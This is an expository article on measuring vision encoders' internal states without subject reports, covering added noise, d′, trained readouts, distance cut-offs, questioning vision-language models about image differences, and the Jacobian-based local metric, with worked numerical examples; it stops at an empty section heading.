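# Mapping the Internal States of Vision Models Without Subject Reports

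## What it means to map a vision model's states without reports

A vision encoder is a trained neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, which other programs use to sort photographs, find similar pictures or answer questions about a scene. The network also produces many intermediate vectors along the way. Researchers study these vectors to learn what the network has picked up from an image, since they cannot ask it as they could a person. They find out which images can be told apart using their vectors and which images have vectors that lie close together, then build a map from these relations. In much the same way, someone who knows only the road distances between towns can recover the towns' layout.

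### From an image to a vector

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. A layer is one stage of the computation: each of its units takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The number that a unit produces for a given image is its activation. If h₀ is the image and hₗ the list of activations at layer l, then in the simplest kind of network

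hₗ = f(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

where f is the non-linear function, and training sets the weights Wₗ and the constants bₗ.

Real encoders are more elaborate. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so neighbouring units respond to the same kind of edge a few pixels apart. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, represents each patch as a vector, and at every layer updates that vector with information from the other patches. Both usually end in a single vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

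An internal state is the vector of activations that one input produces at one layer. An encoder with 24 layers therefore has 24 internal states for each image, and a map of one layer may differ from a map of another.

Such a vector is hard to interpret on its own. If it begins 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, nothing labels the first number as redness or the second as roundness, because training corrects only the network's final output and leaves the arrangement of the intermediate numbers unconstrained. In the simple network above, one could rotate the whole space of states by replacing every h with Qh, then compensate by replacing the next layer's weights W with WQᵀ. Since WQᵀQh = Wh, the rest of the network would compute exactly what it did before. Nearly every number in the vectors would change, but the distances between them would not: ‖Qh₁ − Qh₂‖ = ‖h₁ − h₂‖. This is the basic reason for describing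 states by their relations. However, the next layer could also compensate for a stretching of the space, which does alter distances, so measuring the distance between states requires an assumption about which distance matters.

Some single units respond to recognisable things, such as stripes or faces, but researchers learn this by running many images through the network and noting which ones activate the unit, so even here the meaning comes from comparison. For example, in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) fed patches of plain colour to 50 encoders. An encoder whose output has 512 numbers turns a patch of one blue into a single vector, which they interpreted by measuring the angle between it and the vectors of neighbouring blues.

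### What a report is, and why an encoder gives none

In human research, a report is a subject's statement or deliberate signal about what they perceive or experience. Spener's *Consciousness, introspection, and subjective measures* describes subjective reports as responses, verbal or otherwise, from people explicitly instructed to give certain information about a perceptual task. A report can be a button press. *The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) describes binocular rivalry, an experiment in which one eye receives a picture of a face and the other a picture of a house. Viewers typically see only one at a time and press a button to indicate which. A number on a scale is also a report. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) uses ratings from 426 people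 with typical colour vision, who judged pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) explains that researchers cannot experience another subject's conscious states, so they track them through behaviour and give priority to what the subject reports.

A report depends on more than the state it describes. Two people with equally good eyesight may differ in how sure they want to be before they answer "I saw it", and the more cautious one will appear to see less. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under noise, separates sensitivity (how well the signal stands out from the noise) from the criterion (how strong the signal must be before the person answers yes). Spener notes that forced-choice tasks, in which the subject must pick which of two displays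 contained the target, largely remove bias towards one answer. The means of reporting can matter too. *Does report modality modulate psychophysical sensitivity?* describes a study of patients with hemispatial neglect, who overlook one side of space after brain damage. All of them reported more stimuli when they answered with the left hand than with the right, although their measured sensitivity was the same for both hands.

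Some human experiments do without reports by inferring what a person perceives from eye movements, pupil size or brain activity, but ideally, according to Duman and colleagues, the experimenters first validate these measures against reports. An encoder provides no reports to validate against, because it takes no instructions and cannot signal deliberately. Its output is one more vector. Engineers can add a final stage that returns a word such as "zebra", but that stage picks from a fixed list after training on labels that people supplied. The word classifies the picture but does not show how the network represents it.

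Vision models give no reports, but researchers can access their internal states in ways no human experiment allows. They can record every activation for as many images as they like and return the network to exactly the same condition each time. They can then apply a readout, an external decision rule that takes the internal states as input and is often a simple classifier trained for the purpose. The researcher's rule, rather than a subject, determines how cautious or rash the decisions are, and anyone can inspect that rule.

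### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model, which joins an encoder to a language model, can be asked what it sees, but its answers may not accurately describe the encoder's states. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a popular design in which a small network translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can take in, and the combined system is then trained, usually on questions about pictures. This training favours correct answers but does not specifically favour accurate descriptions of the encoder's states, and there is now a good deal of evidence that the answers do not always match those states.

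Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared vision-language models with direct readouts of their encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching corresponding points between images. The models' answers dropped to near chance on tasks where the readouts did much better. Fu and colleagues could still recover the visual information at every layer about as accurately as from the encoder itself, so it had not been lost along the way. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap for charts. Simple readouts recovered the positions of data points from the encoders with 100% test accuracy, although the models failed to list the coordinates correctly.

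In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested what happens when a picture conflicts with expectation. They paired ordinary images with edited ones, such as a two-legged ostrich with a three-legged one, and asked for the number of legs. Across 197 pairs, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar count instead of the true one, a readout from at least one middle layer of the language model had put more than half of its probability on the true count.

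In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that the question was about. On a set of 83 images, readouts from the encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean versions with 72–79% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, while the models' top answers changed in only 2–11% of cases. Two limitations weaken this result slightly. Zhang chose the 83 images because one of the six models barely reacted when they were blurred, so that model's low figure is partly due to the selection (the other five changed 6–11% of their answers). Detecting that a region is blurry is also easier than representing the detail that the question asks for.

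A model can also describe an image without having any visual state to report. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, questions about pictures without attaching any. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. In an earlier study, Kawakita and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the similarity of the same 93 colours from their six-character hex codes alone. They then matched the model's colours to the human ones using only the pattern of similarity ratings, with no colour labels. This matched 91.4% of the colours correctly, compared with about 1% expected by chance. A version of GPT-4 that received actual colour patches did slightly worse. A human-like map made from a model's verbal ratings is therefore not, on its own, evidence of how an encoder represents colour.

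The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds mixed results on whether language models have any privileged access to their own states. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which experimenters insert a known pattern into a model's activations and check whether its report reflects the pattern. The report sometimes does, but not consistently. *Don't Ask* (2026) adds that asking a model to rate its own state numerically can disturb that state. All of this work concerns language models, and it gives little reason to treat a vision-language model's answers as testimony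 about its encoder. Those answers are better treated as behaviour that a map of the states may help to explain.

### Discriminability and similarity

Discriminability is how reliably an observer or a readout can use the states that two inputs produce to tell those inputs apart, given some noise. For example, someone who patches a white wall with paint from a second tin labelled as the same white may, in poor light, see the patch on one look and miss it on the next. The threshold, or just noticeable difference (JND), is the smallest change that an observer can detect at a fixed success rate. With two options, experimenters often set that rate at 75%, because guessing alone gives 50% correct. The JND is a statistical quantity because of the noise, and the usual index of discriminability, d′, measures the gap between two states in units of noise.

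Similarity is how close together a system places two inputs. Orange is more similar to red than to blue. No one with ordinary colour vision would confuse any two of the three, so a discrimination test returns a perfect score for every pair and cannot show which pair is closer. By contrast, most people would rate the two whites on the wall as identical, and only a discrimination test would reveal the difference. An encoder could do well on similarity and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Ehab and colleagues make this distinction between their own work on local colour thresholds and an earlier study of whether networks and people arrange a whole set of colours alike.

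### Where the two measurements come from

Threshold measurement began in the nineteenth century with Ernst Heinrich Weber, an anatomist who studied how people compare lifted weights. He found that the just noticeable difference (JND) is roughly a constant fraction of the starting weight, ΔI = kI. If k is 0.02, a person needs 2 extra grams to notice a change from 100 grams, and 20 extra grams to notice one from 1,000. Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale of sensation by counting each JND as one equal step. The number of steps from a starting intensity I₀ to I is then about (1/k) ln(I/I₀), so going from 100 to 1,000 grams takes about 115 steps, as does going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this account, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Weber's rule holds approximately for many sensory dimensions, but not for the wavelength of light.

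Colour varies in more than one dimension, so in 1942 David MacAdam measured just-noticeable differences (JNDs) in many directions around points on a standard colour diagram. He found that they form ellipses whose size and orientation vary across the diagram. A step of fixed length may therefore be obvious in one region and invisible in another.

In 1962 Roger Shepard published a method of similarity scaling, a form of multidimensional scaling, that takes data on how similar items are and tries to arrange them as points, with more similar items closer together. It needs no physical measurement of the items. For pure hues it recovers the colour circle, placing violet near red even though their wavelengths lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. Amos Tversky objected in 1977 that human similarity judgements can be asymmetric, which distances in a space cannot reproduce. For example, people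 find it more natural to say that 101 is like 100 than that 100 is like 101.

Philosophers have developed a related idea, the quality space. A mental quality is the property of a perceptual state that makes seeing red, say, different from seeing green. Such a quality is hard to describe by itself, so Wilfrid Sellars, W. V. Quine and later Austen Clark proposed describing each one by its relations to the others. The result is a map in which each mental quality is identified by its location. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, argues for building this map from JNDs. The experimenter starts from any stimulus and works outwards, one just noticeable step at a time, until the subject can no longer perceive further changes. Rosenthal prefers this to asking people how alike their experiences seem, because nobody can independently check such judgements.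 Any sign that a subject has discriminated two stimuli counts, including forced choices made without awareness. Philosophers dispute whether a location in such a space captures what it is like to see red, but building the space requires no description of experience, so researchers can attempt something like it with an encoder.

### Three questions about any such map

An encoder always returns the same vector for the same image, so researchers who map its states have to add the noise that makes human thresholds meaningful. They also have to choose the layer, the images and the distance measure, and each choice can change the result.

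The validity of a map is also uncertain, because a readout can find a difference between two states even if the rest of the model never uses that difference, as the blurred images suggest. A map full of such differences would describe the readout's abilities more than the model's. Finally, a match between a model and people can have more than one explanation. If an encoder and human subjects arrange colours in the same way, they may process colour similarly in some respect, or both arrangements may reflect regularities in the world or in language. GPT-4's colour ratings, made without seeing any colours, are a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

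## When two internal states count as different

Suppose two image files show the same white wall, except that one pixel in the second is slightly brighter. An encoder will almost always return different vectors for them. The difference may only appear in the sixth decimal place, but a trained encoder normally computes without randomness, so a program that compares the numbers exactly can tell the two images apart on every trial. By that standard, the encoder's just noticeable difference is the smallest change an image file can hold, one step out of 255 in one colour of one pixel. It would be equally small for brightness, blur and nearly everything else, so a map of thresholds would have no structure.

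People have thresholds because the same stimulus never has quite the same effect twice. Light reaches the eye irregularly and nerve cells respond irregularly, so people can't distinguish a small enough difference from this variation. Computers round numbers, which removes some tiny differences, but the rounding depends on whether the software stores each number in 16 or 32 bits and has little to do with vision.

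Researchers who want thresholds from an encoder must therefore supply the missing noise or a criterion to replace it. They can add noise to the activations, train a readout on images that vary, set a cut-off on distance, or question a model that answers in words. The same encoder can have quite different thresholds depending on the method.

### Adding noise to the activations

The most direct method adds a random number to each activation. The state h becomes h + ε, where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. This matrix specifies how much the noise varies in each unit and how far the noise in different units rises and falls together. Each image now produces a cloud of possible states instead of a single point. If the clouds for two images have centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance, then

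d′ = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)]

When every unit receives independent noise with the same standard deviation σ, this simplifies to the distance between the centres divided by the noise:

d′ = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / σ

If a state has only two units and two images produce states that differ by (0.2, 0.1), the distance between the states is √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224. d′ is then about 2.24 with noise of 0.1 per unit and about 0.45 with noise of 0.5.

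The success rate for a given d′ depends on the task. In a two-alternative choice, the observer receives one noisy state from each image and must decide which state came from which image. The best strategy compares how far each state lies along the line joining the two centres. Both states carry noise, so their difference is √2 times as noisy as either one, and the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives about 94% correct with the lower noise and 62% with the higher. If the observer receives only one state and must name its image, the proportion is Φ(d′/2), or about 87% and 59%, using the same encoder and images in every case.

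The absolute size of such a threshold therefore means little, but ratios between thresholds are more informative. In the two-alternative task, 75% correct requires a d′ of about 0.95, so the states must lie 0.095 apart with the lower noise and 0.477 apart with the higher. Suppose that brightening a dark patch by one unit moves the state by 0.224, and brightening a light patch by one unit moves it half as far. With the lower noise, the thresholds are 0.43 units for the dark patch and 0.85 for the light one. With the higher noise, they are 2.13 and 4.27. All the thresholds are five times larger, but the light patch's threshold is still twice the dark patch's.

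These ratios assume that the state changes in proportion to the change in the image, which is usually reasonable only for small changes. They also assume that the noise keeps the same shape when its size changes. If the noise is 0.1 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second, a difference of (0.2, 0.1) has a d′ of 2.01, while a difference of (0.1, 0.2) has a d′ of only 1.08. With equal noise in both units, the two differences would be equally easy to detect. Correlated noise also matters. If the noise is 0.1 in both units with a correlation of 0.5, (0.2, 0.1) has a d′ of 2.00 and (0.2, −0.1) has a d′ of 3.06.

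Experimenters can measure the shape of the noise in a brain by repeating a stimulus, but for an encoder they have to choose it, and a choice that looks natural can be arbitrary. For example, multiplying every activation in a layer by ten leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer scales its inputs back down, but it makes d′ ten times as large for the same added noise. Adding the same amount of noise to two layers, or to two encoders, therefore does not make their thresholds comparable.

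One remedy is to set the noise as a fraction of each unit's spread over a collection of images. This cancels the scaling, but the thresholds then depend on the collection. Another is to add the noise to the image, perhaps by imitating camera grain, and let the network carry it through to the states. This requires an assumption about cameras, which can be checked. For very small changes, either kind of noise leads to the local metric, the subject of the next section.

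### Training a readout on images that vary

An experimenter can also get variation from the images themselves. Many photographs show a cup on the left of a plate, and many scatterplots show the same correlation. If the task is to judge the shared property, the other differences among these images act as noise, even though the network is deterministic.

Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, used this method to measure how well a simple program could judge correlation from pictures of scatterplots. Correlation here means Pearson's r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Each plot had 100 dots on a canvas 300 pixels square, without axes or labels. A fixed model of early human vision converted each plot into about 1,000 texture statistics, such as how strongly edges of a given orientation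 and size appear and how often they occur together. The model uses a formula rather than a trained network, so the study illustrates the readout method but does not map an encoder.

Reda and colleagues subtracted the statistics of the right-hand plot from those of the left-hand plot and trained a linear classifier to decide which plot had the higher correlation. The classifier used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of features that best separates two groups relative to the spread within them. In the simplest case, its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂). This is closely related to the d′ formula above, but here Σ comes from the training images instead of being chosen by the experimenter.

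They then tested 100 simulated participants. Each of these was the trained classifier working through new plots, 400 pairs at each of six reference correlations from 0.3 to 0.8. For each participant and reference correlation, they fitted a psychometric curve, which plots the proportion of correct answers against the size of the difference. In a two-alternative task it rises from 50% towards 100%. They fitted a Weibull function, which in a common form is

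P(x) = 1 − ½ exp[−(x/α)^β]

where x is the difference, α sets its scale and β sets how steeply the curve rises. The 75% threshold is then x = α(ln 2)^(1/β). If α were 0.12 and β were 2, for example, it would be 0.10.

Reda and colleagues refitted human data from an earlier experiment using the same method they used for the classifier. The classifier's average thresholds fell inside or right next to the 95% confidence intervals of the human thresholds. At a correlation of about 0.4, two plots had to differ by roughly 0.1 for a reliable judgement. The threshold shrank as the correlation rose, both for people and for the classifier. The classifier was trained only on the true correlations, not on human answers.

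This match is striking, but it may have little to do with vision. Reda and colleagues generated the dots by random sampling at each target correlation. The correlation in a random sample of 100 points usually differs slightly from the target, with a standard deviation of about (1 − r²)/10, which is 0.09 at a correlation of 0.3 but only 0.04 at 0.8. Unless the program forced every sample to match its target, any reasonably good readout would compare high correlations more accurately. The simulated participants also varied less than real ones, as expected when they differ only in the set of plots.

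A trained readout has other weaknesses. Its threshold depends on how much training it received and how complicated a rule it can learn. If the task is to separate two fixed images, a readout can succeed perfectly, and there is again no threshold. A readout can also succeed for an irrelevant reason, so researchers often train a second one on shuffled labels to see how much of the performance comes from the readout itself.

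Zhang checked the blurred-image readouts described earlier in two ways. A more flexible, non-linear readout scored at most two percentage points higher than the linear one, so the linear readout was not missing much. The linear readouts also scored 86–91% on images where blurring had affected a model's answers more strongly, so their lower scores on the main set were not simply due to a limit on what they could learn.

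A readout's failure is harder to interpret, because the readout may miss information that is present. Many readouts first average the vectors of all the patches in an image. Poor results from such averages do not prove that the individual patches lack the information, according to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026). In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a vision-language model answered at least 93% of questions correctly for five visual attributes, while none of three readouts exceeded 67%. Three of the attributes concerned a part of a person, such as the hair or skin, which covers only a few patches. Averaging may have diluted the information too much for the readouts to detect it.

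### Setting a cut-off on distance

The simplest criterion treats two states as different when the distance between them exceeds a fixed cut-off c. It needs no simulated noise or training. However, it makes much the same assumption as equal, independent noise in each unit, because a cut-off of 0.1 picks out the same pairs as a 75% threshold with noise of about 0.105 per unit. Unlike the noise model, a cut-off gives no psychometric curve, because pairs switch abruptly from identical to different at c.

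The choice of distance matters as much as the value of c. Cosine similarity, a common measure, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 whenever the vectors point in the same direction, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) count as identical under any cut-off on the angle, although the straight-line distance between them is 1.41.

A cut-off also works best if the distance grows steadily as the image changes, which it may not do. In a pilot experiment, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, altered the contrast of 50 photographs to 50 different levels and compared the encoder's vectors for the original and altered versions. On average, the altered image was slightly more similar to the original at level 10 than at level 5. The similarity was only 0.4–0.6% higher, but a cut-off between the two values would count the smaller alteration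 as noticeable and the larger one as invisible. People began to notice the alteration at about level 6.

Some of this may be due to how Chen and colleagues altered the contrast. They passed each pixel's brightness through an S-shaped curve that became flatter with each level. At the first levels the curve is steep enough to increase the contrast of mid-grey areas, but by about level 12 it leaves their contrast unchanged. A higher level may therefore not take an image further from the original. For example, a photograph made up mostly of mid-greys could be closer to the original at level 10 than at level 5.

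The same distortion also affects some encoders more than others. When Chen and colleagues blurred 1,008 photographs or changed their colours, similarity to the original dropped fastest in the smaller of two InternViT encoders. Using one similarity cut-off for all encoders would therefore give that encoder the lowest distortion thresholds, whether or not the rest of its model can use the differences.

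### Asking a model that can answer

With a vision-language model, an experimenter can run something closer to an ordinary perception experiment by showing the model two images and asking whether they differ. Chen and colleagues did this with 20 models and about 489,000 altered images. They compared an original with increasingly distorted versions until the model answered yes. The answer counted only if the model also answered yes at the next two levels and a separate language model found no contradiction in its explanation. The threshold was the average level of the first yes that counted.

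Twelve people provided the human thresholds. On average, their thresholds were lower than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model overall, in each of three groups of changes. The gap was 26.2% for low-level distortions such as blur and noise, 89.0% for added content such as masks and watermarks, and 40.8% for changes in the camera's angle or distance.

The first figure is misleadingly small. JPEG compression dominated the average because it had 100 levels, while the other distortions had 50. It was also the only distortion where the best models did better than people: GPT-4o detected it at level 41 on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 44 and people at 53. Without JPEG, the human average is about 63% lower than Gemini's. But people looked for the level at which the image appeared to flicker, whereas the models answered a question about a pair of images. Flicker can make a small change much easier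 to see, so part of the gap may come from the different tasks.

The wording of the question also affected the thresholds. When Chen and colleagues named the type of distortion in the question, the thresholds of four models fell by an average of 38.4% for blur and 68.1% for banding (visible stripes in smooth areas such as sky). The encoder received the same images either way. Several smaller models had high thresholds largely because they gave incomplete or meaningless responses, which in some cases made up over 80% of the total.

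Yes-or-no questions raise the criterion problem again, because a model that tends to say yes can appear very sensitive. In the contrast pilot, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in about 75% of comparisons at the lowest levels, where people could not reliably see one. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B never reported a difference at those levels. Yet in the main experiment, the smaller model had the worse contrast threshold, at level 36 compared with 26 for the larger model. The smaller model's pilot result therefore seems to reflect a tendency to say yes more than unusually sharp vision.

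All 20 models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the gaps between these models and humans are best treated as historical. A later study, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), avoids some of the difficulties by using forced choices. It shows models from the Qwen and Gemma 3 families two patches of visual noise side by side and asks which has the higher contrast. The difference varies from clearly higher on the left to clearly higher on the right, and a model that always answered "left" would be right only half the time. For another task, with shapes that range from angular to round, the study first finds each model's boundary between the two, which lies at 0.73 on the study's scale for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma 3. Measuring from this boundary keeps a model's preference for one word from being mistaken for poor discrimination.

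This study records the scores, or logits, that the model assigns to the possible answers, as well as the chosen answer. The scores help with the missing noise, which is still a problem when a model answers in words. If the software always picks the highest-scoring answer, the same pair of images gets the same answer every time. If it picks at random according to the scores, a setting called the temperature determines how random the choice is. If there are two answers whose scores differ by z, and the temperature is T, the higher-scoring answer appears with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). For z = 1, that is 88% at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower a model's threshold by changing the temperature, as with the noise in the two-unit example.

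Even consistent answers may not come from the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models give the same answer to a classic visual illusion even after an edit to the picture changes the correct answer. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found that two current models often reported illusions in the same direction as people, even after being told the truth about the picture. The models may represent the figures as people do, or they may have learnt how people describe such figures. When a model calls two identical grey patches different, its answer alone does not show which explanation is correct.

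### How far answers understate the encoder

The mismatch described earlier between answers and states can be large even for simple pictures. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that simple readouts of the encoders in two small models could judge pairs of circles and count the intersections of two lines with at least 99.47% accuracy, while vision-language models often failed such tasks in words. Fu and colleagues also found a wide gap when they asked which of four points in one photograph matched a point in another. Choosing the point with the most similar patch vector in the encoder DINOv2 gave 81.9% correct. A vision-language model built on the same encoder scored 17.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 25.1% when a blank image replaced the photographs.

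Questioning a vision model through an attached language model can change which encoder appears to see best. Fu and colleagues compared four encoders on six tasks, and DINOv2 scored highest on five of them when its states were read out directly. When they attached each encoder to the same language model, the DINOv2 version did not come first on any of them. Someone who ranked the encoders by questioning the models would have reached the wrong conclusion about their states. Training extra vectors to place before the question helped only slightly. Retraining the language model usually helped more than retraining the encoder, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in using the visual information.

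Information can be lost at different stages. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compared readouts from successive parts of two models on photographs of everyday objects. Readouts from the encoder were 98.0% accurate in both models. In BLIP-2, accuracy fell to 57.6% for a readout at the response stage and 38.0% for the written answers. In InstructBLIP, the readout at the response stage was still 95.0% accurate, but the written answers were only 70.0% correct. The same work found that encoders themselves often fail to capture how objects are arranged, so a poor answer about position may accurately reflect a poor internal state. The wrong answers about animals' legs described earlier seem to arise late. By the same measure as before, Zhou and colleagues found the true count at a middle layer in 62.5% of such cases for the 7B version of that model, compared with about half for the 3B version.

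One explanation is that models compare things by name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a marked shape and asked them to find it among four in a second image. With randomly generated squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B chose correctly 29.0% of the time, while comparing its internal vectors for the shapes gave the correct answer 74.2% of the time. With familiar shapes such as stars, the model reached 97.3% when it could reason in words first. Teaching models invented names for the squiggles also improved their answers.

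*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) disputes how much of this gap is due to names. The readout in the earlier work was given each shape's location, while the model had to find the shapes itself. Exact copies of a shape also have identical pixels, so comparing the right regions at the encoder's output is nearly perfect and mostly measures the input. Zhang instead trained a readout on the model's state at the position where it produces its answer. For squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, compared with 64% for this readout and 100% for the comparison of regions. The gap between the model and the fairer readout was nearly the same for shapes with names.

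With real photographs, that gap almost vanished. When the task was to match parts of different objects of the same kind, such as two cars, the model answered 43.8% correctly and the readout at the answer position was correct on 43.3%. On images without drawn markers, a readout from the marked regions scored about 16 points higher than the one at the answer position, so the language model held information about the match that did not reach the answer position. Zhang then retrained only the components that compare one image with the other, which make up 0.02% of the model's parameters. Accuracy on the task rose by 25 to 28 points in the two models tested, with no change to either encoder. A threshold measured by questioning the models could have improved just as much while every state in the encoder stayed the same.

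## Sensitivity to small changes around one image

Once an experimenter has chosen the noise, any two images have a definite d′. Computing it for every possible pair is infeasible because the 150,528 numbers in a typical image can change in any combination. For small changes around one image, however, calculus can be used to derive a single matrix that gives the discriminability of every change. This matrix is the local metric, which researchers also call the metric tensor, the pullback metric or the Fisher information matrix, depending on their field.

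### Building the local metric

A smooth curve looks straight if one zooms in far enough, and the same is true of a network's response to an image. Let h(x) be the state that image x produces at some layer, and let e be a small change to the image, written as a list of changes to its pixel values. Then

h(x + e) ≈ h(x) + Je

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each unit and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that unit's activation rises as that pixel value rises. For the simple kind of network described earlier, the Jacobian at layer l comes from multiplying the weights of all the layers up to that point:

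J = DₗWₗ … D₂W₂D₁W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the non-linear function at each unit. If the function replaces negative results with zero, the slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. A different image activates different units, so it usually has a different Jacobian.

The formula for d′ depends on the difference between the centres of two noisy states, which is now Je. Substituting it gives

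d′ = √[(Je)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Je)] = √(eᵀMe), where M = JᵀΣ⁻¹J

*Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) derives this expression for normally distributed noise that stays the same from image to image. Doubling a small change doubles its d′.

The rows and columns of M stand for pixel values, so an experimenter can compare two layers, or two encoders, without matching their units. With equal, independent noise, the rotation that makes single activations so hard to interpret also leaves M unchanged, because replacing J with QJ gives JᵀQᵀQJ = JᵀJ.

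Changes can also involve many pixels at once. For example, the colour of a plain patch depends on only three numbers, its red, green and blue values. If G is the matrix of derivatives of the pixel values with respect to those three numbers, then GᵀMG is a 3 × 3 metric for the patch's colour.

### A worked example

Take an image with two pixels and a layer with two units. Raising the first pixel by 1 raises the first unit by 2 and the second unit by 1. Raising the second pixel by 1 leaves the first unit alone and raises the second by 1. In matrix form, with rows separated by semicolons, J = [2, 0; 1, 1]. If each unit has independent noise with a variance of 1,

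M = JᵀJ = [5, 1; 1, 1]

For a change of 1 in the first pixel, e = (1, 0) and eᵀMe = 5, so d′ is √5 ≈ 2.24. The same change in the second pixel gives a d′ of 1.

The threshold here is the size of change that gives a d′ of 1. (The 75% thresholds used earlier would be about 5% smaller.) Changes at threshold form an ellipse, given by 5e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂² = 1. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M scales without turning. M scales each eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, and the threshold in that direction is 1/√λ. The eigenvalues are 5.24 and 0.76, so the thresholds are 0.44 in the most sensitive direction and 1.14 in the least sensitive one. The most sensitive direction is mostly the first pixel with a little of the second, at 13 degrees to the first pixel's axis. MacAdam's ellipses are the same kind of figure, measured in people.

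Now let the first unit have a noise variance of 4 while the second keeps its variance of 1. The network is unchanged, but

M = JᵀΣ⁻¹J = [2, 1; 1, 1]

and the thresholds become 0.62 and 1.62. Their ratio is still 2.62, which is a coincidence of these numbers. The most sensitive direction, however, now lies at 32 degrees, having turned by about 18 degrees.

That turn can reverse the prediction of which change is easier to detect. Raising the first pixel by 1 and raising both pixels by 0.71 are changes of the same overall length. The change to the first pixel is easier to detect when the noise is equal (a d′ of 2.24 against 2.00), but the change to both pixels is easier when the noise is unequal (1.58 against 1.41). An experimenter who assumes the wrong noise will therefore get the wrong sensitivity map, even with a perfect Jacobian.

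We also can't tell from the thresholds alone which assumption about the noise is right. If the first unit responded half as strongly and both units had a variance of 1, M would again be [2, 1; 1, 1]. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, face the same ambiguity with people, because a high threshold could come from a weak signal or a lot of noise. They assign all the variation to noise in their model and describe this as a convention, not a finding about the eye.

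*Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) derives the metric for any additive noise and finds that it depends on the shape of the noise distribution as well as the noise's amplitude and the slopes of the units' responses. Non-Gaussian noise that is independent from unit to unit has the same effect on the metric as Gaussian noise with the responses rescaled.

### What the metric bounds

Fisher information is a general measure of how much a noisy response reveals about its cause. If r is the noisy state and p(r|x) is its probability given image x, the Fisher information matrix is

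I(x) = E[∇log p(r|x) ∇log p(r|x)ᵀ]

where E is the average over the noise and ∇ takes the rate of change with respect to each pixel value. A large entry on the diagonal means that a small change to that pixel makes a large difference to how probable the observed states are. For normal noise with a fixed covariance, the gradient is JᵀΣ⁻¹(r − h(x)). Averaging its product with itself gives JᵀΣ⁻¹J, which is the local metric M.

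The name matters because of the Cramér–Rao inequality, a theorem from statistics. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) explains it with an observer who estimates a colour from the noisy firing of nerve cells, so the estimates vary from trial to trial. If they are right on average, their covariance cannot fall below the inverse of the Fisher information, whatever method the observer uses. The bound doesn't hold without that condition, because an observer could give the same answer every time, and those estimates wouldn't vary.

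For the two-pixel image with equal noise, M⁻¹ = [0.25, −0.25; −0.25, 1.25], so no unbiased readout can estimate the first pixel with a standard deviation below √0.25 = 0.5. This limit is slightly higher than the threshold of 0.45 that M gives for the same pixel, because the estimate has to allow for an unknown change in the second pixel, while the threshold is for detecting a known change. The two calculations agree along the axes of the ellipse.

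When the change is known in advance, √(eᵀMe) is the highest d′ that any readout of the noisy state can reach. A linear readout with weights Σ⁻¹Je reaches it, so a trained readout that falls short is not using all the relevant information in the state. In an encoder, this limit depends on the noise the experimenter added, so comparing it across directions is more informative than its absolute value.

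### The most and least noticeable changes

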